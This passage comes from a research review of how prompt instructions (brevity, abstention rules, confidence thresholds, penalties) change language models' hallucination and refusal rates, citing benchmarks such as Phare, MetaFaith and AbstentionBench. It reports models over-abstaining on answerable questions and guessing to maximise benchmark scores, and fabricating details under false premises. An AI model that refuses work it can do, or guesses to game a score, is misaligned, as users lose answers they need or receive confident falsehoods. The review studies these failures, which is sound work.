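Qwen3 32B was far more accurate than Qwen3 0.6B throughout one set of long factual answers, so the paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable needs qualification. The larger model did deteriorate faster relative to where it began. Its unsupported share rose by 152.8%, from 11.1% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smaller model's rose by 13.9%, from 63.0% to about 72%.

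Asking for many facts at once may also cause errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared separate questions, each answered in one sentence, with longer requests for several facts. Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions, and in the longer answers accuracy fell for the facts requested later. Facts exhaustion is a poor explanation for this, because the prompt determined which facts the answer had to include. The researchers suggest that recall becomes harder as the model handles more requests.

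### Brief answers to false-premise questions

Giskard, a company that tests AI models, found that brevity made fabrication worse on a different kind of question. Its benchmark, *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), includes questions based on satirical and other non-factual texts in English, French and Spanish. One asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No such plan existed, but a model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a secret agreement, which it called the "Colère" plan.

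The researchers put 876 such questions to 17 non-reasoning models. Some prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and others asked for an answer that was brief, concise or only a few words long. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer passed if it did not present the satirical story as fact, so the score measures resistance to a false story, not the precision of the whole answer.

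Asking for brief answers significantly lowered the scores of 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%.

| Result with a request for brevity | Models |
|---|---|
| Significantly worse | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) |
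| No significant difference | DeepSeek V3 (original version), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max |

The paper's statistical tests show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were significantly affected and GPT-4o mini was not, but press coverage in The Decoder described the first three as largely stable and GPT-4o mini as significantly affected.

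Each model answered about 446 questions with a brief prompt and 430 with a neutral one. These add up to the 876 questions in the set, so each model apparently answered each question with only one of the two prompts, and one group of questions may have been slightly harder than the other. But with groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points, so it is unlikely to explain a fall of 20.

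### Whether a correction needs more room

Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's first post on the results, that the effect "seems to occur because effective rebuttals generally require longer explanations". By this account, a model told to be brief must give either a short invented answer or a rejection that looks unhelpful. A full correction does take more words, since it has to identify the false premise, explain the error and give the right information.

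Phare did not test this interpretation of the scores separately. The scoring rules also weaken it, because the judges accepted replies saying that the model was not aware of the event. Suppose a user asks which royal medal Edda Varnholt, the fictional geologist, won in 1952. "She never won one" is correct and four words long. Lack of room can't explain why a model would invent a medal instead, although a model might still treat such a short reply as unhelpful.

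The wording of the prompts could also explain the result. Three of the four English prompts that asked for brevity also told the model that it "must answer" the question, while only one of the four neutral prompts did. That instruction could lead a model to supply a name or date instead of rejecting the premise. Le Jeune and colleagues used several phrasings to reduce the influence of any particular wording, but "must answer" appears in most of the brief prompts. Separating the two effects would require asking the same questions with a length limit alone, with "must answer" alone, and with both.

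*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) placed false claims inside ordinary tasks, such as a request to explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion, and found that routine task requests suppress factual correction. Some of the tasks also set requirements for the output, such as LaTeX format, a concise style and a 50-word limit. If a task request can discourage correction, brevity may be only one of several demands that make a model less likely to check the premise.

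### Why the effect depends on the task

The results from Phare and from Zhao and colleagues are compatible because the tasks give the model different choices. When a user asks for a biography, the model selects which facts to include, and a tight word limit lets it keep to those it is most likely to get right. In a false-premise question, the user asks for a particular detail that doesn't exist, and an invented detail is often the shortest reply that fits. Differences between models can't easily explain the contrast, since GPT-4o appears in both studies.

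The same instruction can therefore help with "Tell me about Edda Varnholt" and hurt with "Which medal did Edda Varnholt win?" Users often don't know that a question assumes something false, so they can't reliably limit the brief prompt to questions that don't.

The effect of brevity on accuracy is harder to interpret for questions with a supplied document. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared answers to 50 questions when the prompt asked for one short sentence, a neutral style or a detailed answer. The documents supported a larger share of the claims in the concise answers, but the detailed answers did better after a statistical adjustment for length. The paper attributes the apparent advantage of concise answers to the smaller number of claims to check. However, an instruction to be brief works mainly by shortening the answer, so adjusting for length removes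 much of the effect that a user would see.

Brevity can also improve accuracy on problems where a long answer gives the model more chances to make mistakes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested four larger open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, science and other benchmark problems. The prompts limited mathematical answers to under 50 words and reading-comprehension answers to 10. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 26.3 points, while that of three small models fell by 3.1.

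Hakim had selected these 115 problems from a set of 1,485 because large models did worse on them than small ones. Accuracy on problems chosen for poor results may improve with almost any change to the prompt, so the gain is weak evidence about the other 1,370. Brevity also didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. BoolQ and the other benchmarks measure whether the final answer is right and don't count invented details.

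*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) provides little evidence that reasoning models are better at noticing a false premise before writing a short answer. It covers Giskard's later, expanded test from December 2025, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but they had no statistically significant advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises. The report doesn't compare brief and neutral prompts for reasoning models, and the 2026 studies above don't measure how a request for brevity changes these models' rate of fabrication on false-premise questions.

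## Whether a model can tell when it is unsure

Language models have a signal of their own uncertainty that separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but prompt instructions only partly get them to use it. Telling a model to express doubt brings its wording somewhat closer to its actual confidence. Telling small open models exactly how confident they must be before answering barely changes what they do, and four large commercial models still guessed too often under such a rule.

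### Three ways to read a model's confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, which is easiest to interpret when each answer can be written only one way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, rewrote SimpleQA questions as multiple choice and read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 right after the word "Answer:". For free-form answers, researchers can show the model its own answer in a new conversation, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability of the "correct" option, called P(True). Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked this with the two options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the option listed first.

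Another measure of a model's confidence is how often its repeated answers agree. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, generated 20 more answers to each question and had Gemini 2.0 Flash check whether each one supported a given claim. A supporting answer counted as 1, a contradicting one as 0 and an inconclusive one as 0.5, and the average was the model's confidence in the claim. If 14 of 20 biographies of Edda Varnholt, the fictional geologist, gave her birthplace as Lübeck, four named another town and two were inconclusive, the model's confidence in Lübeck would be (14 + 1)/20, or 75%. This method works without token probabilities, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

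In an example published in September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Comparing the answers shows that the model didn't know the date, but it answered every time despite the instruction.

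The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These levels were worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Moon's tests of small open models, stated confidence was close to the maximum for nearly every answer, so it carried little information.

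### How researchers measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

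The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

A separate measure, AUROC, shows how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores about 0.61.

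If a researcher relabelled the 90% group as 75% and the 60% group as 55%, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUROC would still be 0.61. The new labels would match each group's accuracy without helping the model find the 15 wrong answers in its more confident group.

### What post-training does to confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and P(IK). P(IK) is an estimate of whether the model knows the answer, and it came from an extra output trained for the purpose. Moon recounts that their models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback until the researchers adjusted the temperature. This is a single number that divides the raw scores behind the token probabilities, which makes every prediction more or less extreme.

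Pretraining should, in theory, push a model towards calibration. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the text that came next. If it gave too much probability to a whole group of outputs, scaling that group down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the bias. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead, and that reward need not favour accurate probabilities. GPT-4 measurements from 2023, reprinted in OpenAI's 2025 paper, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

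Moon measured how preference training changed confidence in four open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, the study compared a version trained on sample answers with a version trained further on preferences. Average confidence minus accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points after preference training, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, the two versions had nearly the same calibration error and AUROC. Preference training therefore seems to have inflated the models' confidence without damaging their ability to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct. The four models share much of their training data and methods, so they are weak evidence about other developers' models.

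If a model's confidence still ranks its claims by how likely they are to be correct, an instruction to drop the least certain ones can help, but a figure such as 75% may not match the actual chance of being correct. Moon's results with P(True) show this problem. The models answered every question, and a program kept only the answers whose P(True) exceeded a threshold. With the raw values and a threshold of 75%, this scored worse than abstaining on every question, on a scale that gave three-quarters of a point for each abstention.

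Moon then used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a realistic probability. About 47% of all the models' answers were right. The converted probability was above 50% for 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. It was above 75% for 17% of the answers, and 82% of those were right. The conversion didn't always work on other sets of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which ranges from famous to obscure subjects, the 75% threshold again did worse than answering nothing.

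### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as other possible explanations, such as the topic of the question or how easily a search could find relevant text.

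To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it processed 500 of the questions. They had recorded the difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct. The model abstained less when they added this difference and more when they subtracted it. They had defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the adjustment may have acted partly on the preference for abstaining itself.

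The prompt also strongly encouraged caution. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The experiment is good evidence that some models use their confidence to decide whether to answer when abstaining is an explicit option, but it doesn't show how well they would do this in an ordinary written answer.

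### Whether hedging matches confidence

A model can also express doubt without abstaining, by writing "possibly" or "I think". MetaFaith tests whether such wording matches the model's confidence. For each claim in an answer, Liu and colleagues took the model's confidence from the 20 repeated samples. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how decisive the wording sounded, from 0 to 1, and scored the answer as follows:

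**faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence**

Suppose a model is 95% confident that Varnholt was a geologist and 30% confident that she won a royal medal. If it states both as plain facts, each with a decisiveness of 1, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.70 and the score is 0.625. If it writes that she "may have won" the medal and Gemini rates that wording at 0.4, the second gap falls to 0.10 and the score rises to 0.925.

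To compare models, the researchers averaged each model's scores, giving each level of confidence equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this scale. They tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the models scored around 0.5 or lower, and many hardly hedged even when their repeated answers disagreed. Four short instructions to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and no wording was consistently best. Liu and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate strategies, such as step-by-step instructions and personas, on five models. The best of these raised a model's average by up to 0.08. Liu and colleagues call the gains from standard prompts marginal, although 0.2 is a noticeable change for the models that achieved it.

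One method borrows from research on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote system prompts that describe an assistant keenly aware of its own certainty and give examples of hedging language. With these prompts, average scores were up to 0.30 higher than with no instruction and up to 0.24 higher than with a basic instruction to express uncertainty. People preferred answers written with the new prompts to those written with the basic instruction 83% of the time. In a smaller test on four models, prompts with the hedging examples but no description of self-awareness scored at most 0.69, compared with 0.75 for most models with the full prompts.

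Models declined to answer about 1% of the time without an instruction, 7% with the basic instruction and 2% with the metacognitive ones. The basic instruction led models to decline some questions they could have answered. With the metacognitive prompts, models mostly gave hedged answers instead of declining, so accuracy fell less.

These prompts changed the models' wording far more than their confidence, which stayed about the same across instructions in the models tested. A faithful answer can therefore still contain fabrications. A model that firmly states the same false birthplace in all 20 samples gets a perfect score for that claim. Gemini's ratings of decisiveness are also approximate, and their correlation with people's ratings was 0.67 on short answers.

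In MetaFaith's test, Tulu 3 became more faithful at each stage of post-training, although in Moon's measurements the 8B version became more overconfident between the first two stages. Both results can be true because MetaFaith measures how well a model follows an instruction to hedge, and post-training can improve this even while it inflates token probabilities.

### Why tests reward guessing

OpenAI's 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because most tests don't reward them for abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores,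 so a method that reduces fabrication by making a model abstain can appear to make the model worse.

The researchers propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question. Their sample wording begins "Answer only if you are > *t* confident" and then gives the scoring: one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

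**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

Answering is worthwhile if *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) is greater than zero, where *p* is the model's confidence that its answer is correct. Multiplying by 1 − *t* and rearranging gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when *t* is below 0.6 and abstain when *t* is above 0.6.

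| Target *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would penalise it. When the prompt stated the scoring and the researchers graded accordingly,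 the method scored higher than ordinary answering for every model and penalty, though with no penalty the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment supports the claim that ordinary scoring discourages abstention. It doesn't show how much of today's fabrication comes from developers optimizing for such scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise similar models under different scoring rules.

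### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

A stated penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model estimates its chance of being right, compares it with the threshold the penalty sets, and acts on the result. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in medicine, science and general knowledge. In the riskiest condition, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost eight and a refusal scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score only above 8/9 (89%) confidence. The paper compared a prompt without the scoring, a prompt that stated it, and a chain of three prompts that had the model answer the question, estimate its confidence, and then decide whether to submit the answer. The table shows the average points per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

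| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.34 | −3.21 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.89 | −2.50 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.96 | −2.72 | −2.13 |
| o3-mini | −1.69 | −1.74 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.68 | −1.41 | −0.23 |

Stating the penalty made little difference, and every model would have scored higher by refusing every question. Putting the three steps in a single prompt did not consistently help either. Using a separate prompt for each step helped much more, including for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When the penalty for errors was small, however, separate prompts lowered average scores because the models still refused questions on which even random guessing would have gained points on average.

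In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and an error cost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble on one of four boxes, refusals rose to between 93% and 99%, so the models could handle the betting part on its own. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining the steps, rather than doing the arithmetic on its own.

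The four newer commercial models in the *Nature* study did respond to the stakes, abstaining more often as the target rose from 0 to 0.9. But when they answered in the ordinary way, all four had negative scores at targets of 0.75 and 0.9. Under the scoring rule, fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers they gave, respectively, were therefore right. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. They used default settings and did not equalise cost, so the study is a poor basis for ranking the models.

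Moon found that small open models responded much less. Moon tested 12 versions, one from each of three stages of post-training for each of the four models above. The prompt told the model to abstain below a stated probability and specified the credit for abstaining. In half of the runs, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained.

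| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line to the prompt raised abstention at the 75% confidence threshold from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% didn't increase abstention with or without the line. Without the line, models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version.

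Abstention above 90% leaves little room for an increase, but this explains only part of the result. Four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and raising the threshold increased those rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. The high rates also involved over-abstention. At the 50% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, although it got 32% of those right when it had to answer.

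Poor self-knowledge can't be the only problem, because the models also did badly when Moon supplied the probability. Moon showed them one of their own answers, a stated probability that it was correct, and a threshold, and they had to decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, but how often they declined to answer ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

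These results are compatible with the evidence that models use confidence to decide when to abstain. A model may abstain when its confidence falls below its own cutoff, but adjust that cutoff poorly when the prompt states a different one. Kumaran and colleagues also varied the stated threshold and found that abstention increased as the threshold rose, but Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of their questions when the threshold was only 10%.

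For the small models, other wording in the prompt mattered more than the threshold number. At the 75% threshold, they abstained 24% of the time when the prompt described the rule as point penalties, and 55% when it replaced the rule with simple permission to abstain. Under the original rule, adding a request for a short reply reduced abstention from 20% to 9%, so an instruction to be brief can work against an instruction to abstain.

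## Instructions to say "I don't know" on short factual questions

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure usually makes it decline more questions. It drops a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but because it drops some of both, the remaining answers may be only slightly more reliable. At the rates measured on nine open models, a model that was 40% right without the instruction would be about 42% right on the questions it still answers. Newer models vary widely in how they respond to the same instruction. In a 2026 test that told every model to answer only if confident, Claude Opus 4.7 declined roughly a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 declined at most 6%.

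### Declining more and declining better

An instruction to say "I don't know" can make a model decline more questions of every kind, or more of those it would have got wrong in particular. A model that declines one question in ten at random gives fewer false answers, but the answers it does give are no more reliable than before. They become more reliable only if the model declines a larger share of the questions it would have got wrong than of those it would have got right. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement by defining abstention ability as withholding answers when uncertain without compromising performance.

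To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to ask the same questions with and without the instruction and follow each answer from one run to the other. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right without the instruction. With it, the model withdraws a share *r* of those right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. Then:

**accuracy of the remaining answers = a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − w)]**

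If *r* and *w* are equal, the terms in brackets cancel and accuracy stays at *a*, however many questions the model declines. The ratio of right to wrong answers is multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *w*), so the model must withdraw most of its wrong answers to improve the ratio by a large factor. The right answers it withdraws are over-abstentions.

Shaw (2025), in *Can you prompt LLMs to admit when they don't know the answer?*, ran an informal version of this test on GPT-4o. The system prompt told the model to reply with a shrugging emoji if it didn't know the answer. When Shaw asked for a ten-line program to calculate tides in three places, the model replied with the emoji. Without the instruction, it wrote a program that produced a simple wave and ignored the location. With the instruction restored, it wrote a useful program to solve the card game Set. This last request checked that the model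 still answers what it can, a check that many larger tests leave out. Each result came from a single attempt, and Shaw has also seen a model say it didn't know something it had answered earlier.

### Nine open models on 247 obscure questions

*Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, an online project by an independent developer, compared models' answers under two system prompts. One prompt specified only the format of the answer, and the other also told the model to leave the answer blank if it was uncertain. The 247 questions covered obscure facts from random Wikipedia pages, and a separate model judged each reply as correct, incorrect or doubtful. The models tested included Llama 405B, Qwen 72B, reasoning models from DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-oss models. The project was not peer reviewed. It is undated, but the GPT-oss models came out in August 2025.

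| | Share withdrawn under the instruction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 17.4% | 15.2% to 19.7% |
| Right answers | 9.5% | 6.4% to 13.1% |
| Difference | 7.9 points | 3.9 to 11.8 points |

The interval for the difference is entirely above zero, so the models' selectivity is unlikely to be due to chance. However, they kept more than four in five of their wrong answers.

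Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. At these rates, the instruction removes 38 right answers (9.5% of 400) and about 104 wrong ones (17.4% of 600). The table compares this result with two hypothetical models that also leave 142 answers blank.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% |
| 142 answers withdrawn at random | 343 | 515 | 142 | 40% |
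| Withdrawn at the measured rates | 362 | 496 | 142 | 42% |
| 142 wrong answers withdrawn | 400 | 458 | 142 | 47% |

Withdrawing 142 answers at random would have removed 85 errors, and the model's own selection removed only 19 more. Even perfect selection would have raised accuracy only to 47%, because the model left so few answers blank.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the answers will be used. A student checking dates before an exam may prefer 104 fewer errors to 38 more right answers. For someone who will verify every answer anyway, a wrong answer wastes a little time, but a missing one may mean losing a useful lead. At these rates, the instruction does more good than harm unless a right answer is worth nearly three times as much as avoiding an error.

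The balance also depends on how accurate the model is without the instruction. If it gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right, the same rates remove 76 right answers and 35 wrong ones, and accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 80% to 81%. Above a starting accuracy of about 65%, the instruction removes more right answers than wrong ones. This calculation may be too pessimistic for easy questions, since the developer measured the rates on obscure facts and a model may be less likely to withdraw a right answer about a well-known fact.

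Model families also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Llama 405B and Qwen 72B were the most selective and also had the highest accuracy without the instruction. The GPT-oss models showed no evidence of selectivity, and the DeepSeek reasoning models were closer to GPT-oss than to Llama. The instruction might therefore make GPT-oss answer fewer questions without making its answers more reliable. Nine models are too few to show whether better knowledge causes better selection.

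### A stronger warning

More forceful wording can make a model abstain far more often without making it much more selective. In a multiple-choice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the "better to be safe than sorry" prompt had this effect on GPT-4o. The table scales the results to 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | 0 | 63.7% |
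| Option to abstain, with the warning | 300 | 134 | 566 | 69.1% |

With the warning, GPT-4o made 229 fewer errors, a drop of almost two-thirds, but it also gave 337 fewer right answers, more than half of its original total. Most of the drop in errors came from answering fewer questions. If the model had abstained on 566 questions at random, errors would still have fallen to about 158, so selectivity accounts for only about 24 of the 229 errors removed. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose by about five points, and the model answered fewer than half of the questions.

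GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than this result suggests. In a separate calibration set, they were higher for the right answer in 90% of comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. At that rate, if a program had kept only the 434 answers with the highest confidence, more than 80% of them would have been right. GPT-4o became gradually more likely to answer as its confidence rose. The researchers estimated that it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, but it sometimes answered below that level and abstained above it.

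A cutoff near 77% also explains some of the lost right answers. If a model is 70% confident and well calibrated, declining ten such questions removes about seven right answers and three wrong ones. This is sensible only when an error would be very serious, and the warning to GPT-4o didn't specify how serious an error would be. Stating a penalty would supply that information, but models followed such rules poorly in the experiments on penalties and thresholds.

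Wording that works on one model may have almost no effect on another. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence, the wording they used for GPT-4o led Gemma 3 27B to abstain on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. One made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%, a confidence that no answer could exceed. With seven others, Gemma still answered at least a fifth of the questions at that threshold. A developer who tries one sentence and sees no change can't conclude that the model ignores all instructions of this kind.

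### When abstaining is always correct

Some tests reward a model for abstaining on every question. They measure whether the model follows the instruction to say "I don't know", but not whether it abstains only when it should.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) includes a stress test of an instruction to abstain, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The prompt's field for supporting documents was empty, and the system prompt told the model to abstain when evidence was insufficient. Any reply that didn't begin with "abstain" counted as a hallucination. Without the instruction, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered all 100 questions. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62.

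A program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would also have scored 100%. The questions do have answers, and the models may have known many of them, but even a correct answer from memory would have counted as a hallucination. Hintsanen describes the test as a measure of abstention enforcement, not factual accuracy. The two newer models followed the instruction more consistently than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the scores provide no evidence about which models could better recognise what they didn't know.

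Hintsanen's other test included answerable questions. Ten of its 50 items came with a document that contained the answer, and the model should abstain on the other 40, for example because the documents conflicted or left out the needed fact. The instruction reduced the share of hallucinated answers from 30% to zero for GPT-4o, from 38% to zero for GPT-4o mini and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, which both had answered correctly without the instruction.

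With one refusal in a sample of ten, the true rate of over-abstention could be below 1% or above 40%. Hallucinated answers fell to zero, which is good evidence that GPT-4o could follow the instruction when information was missing from the supplied text, but weaker evidence that it could do so when information was missing from its own knowledge.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer. It tested 20 models from 2025 and earlier on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are about the future, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, or leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.

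The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The researchers also counted asking for clarification, adding a clear caveat or correcting a false premise as abstention. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Without a special instruction, Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average abstention recall, at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 66%. Models with more parameters did hardly any better than smaller ones from the same family. Training for reasoning lowered recall in the two pairs of models that allowed a direct comparison, from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it, and from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for a reasoning version from DeepSeek. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through the problem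 and then gave a firm answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues then added a long system prompt that included an instruction to respond "I don't know" rather than guess if the evidence was insufficient for a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). The researchers still doubt that the prompt fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

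Other lines in the prompt may explain the improvement, rather than the "I don't know" line. The prompt also stated that the model had no internet access, gave a knowledge cutoff date, ruled out personal opinions, and instructed the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made incorrect assumptions. These lines closely match the kinds of unanswerable question in the benchmark, so a model could follow them by recognising the type of question, without assessing its own knowledge.

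This also limits how far the result applies to short factual questions. Nobody can know who will host the 2050 Olympics, but a minor geologist's birthplace is on record, and whether a model should decline to give it depends on whether that model has learned it. AbstentionBench gives each question the same label for every model. If a model declines an answerable question that it would have got wrong, the benchmark counts the abstention as inappropriate, even though the model has avoided a fabrication. High precision on the benchmark is consistent with low over-abstention but doesn't measure it.

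### How an extra option draws abstentions

A prompt can also invite a model to abstain just by listing abstention among the possible answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added the option "Unknown" to problems that had a definite answer. A revised version covers three small commercial models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

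Across two sets of 500 true-or-false logic problems, adding an "Unknown" option reduced average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. In such a problem, a model might read that all geologists own a hammer and that Varnholt is a geologist, then judge whether Varnholt owns a hammer. The table shows the results on FLD, the harder set. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

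| Model | Right without the option | Right with the option | "Unknown" | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |

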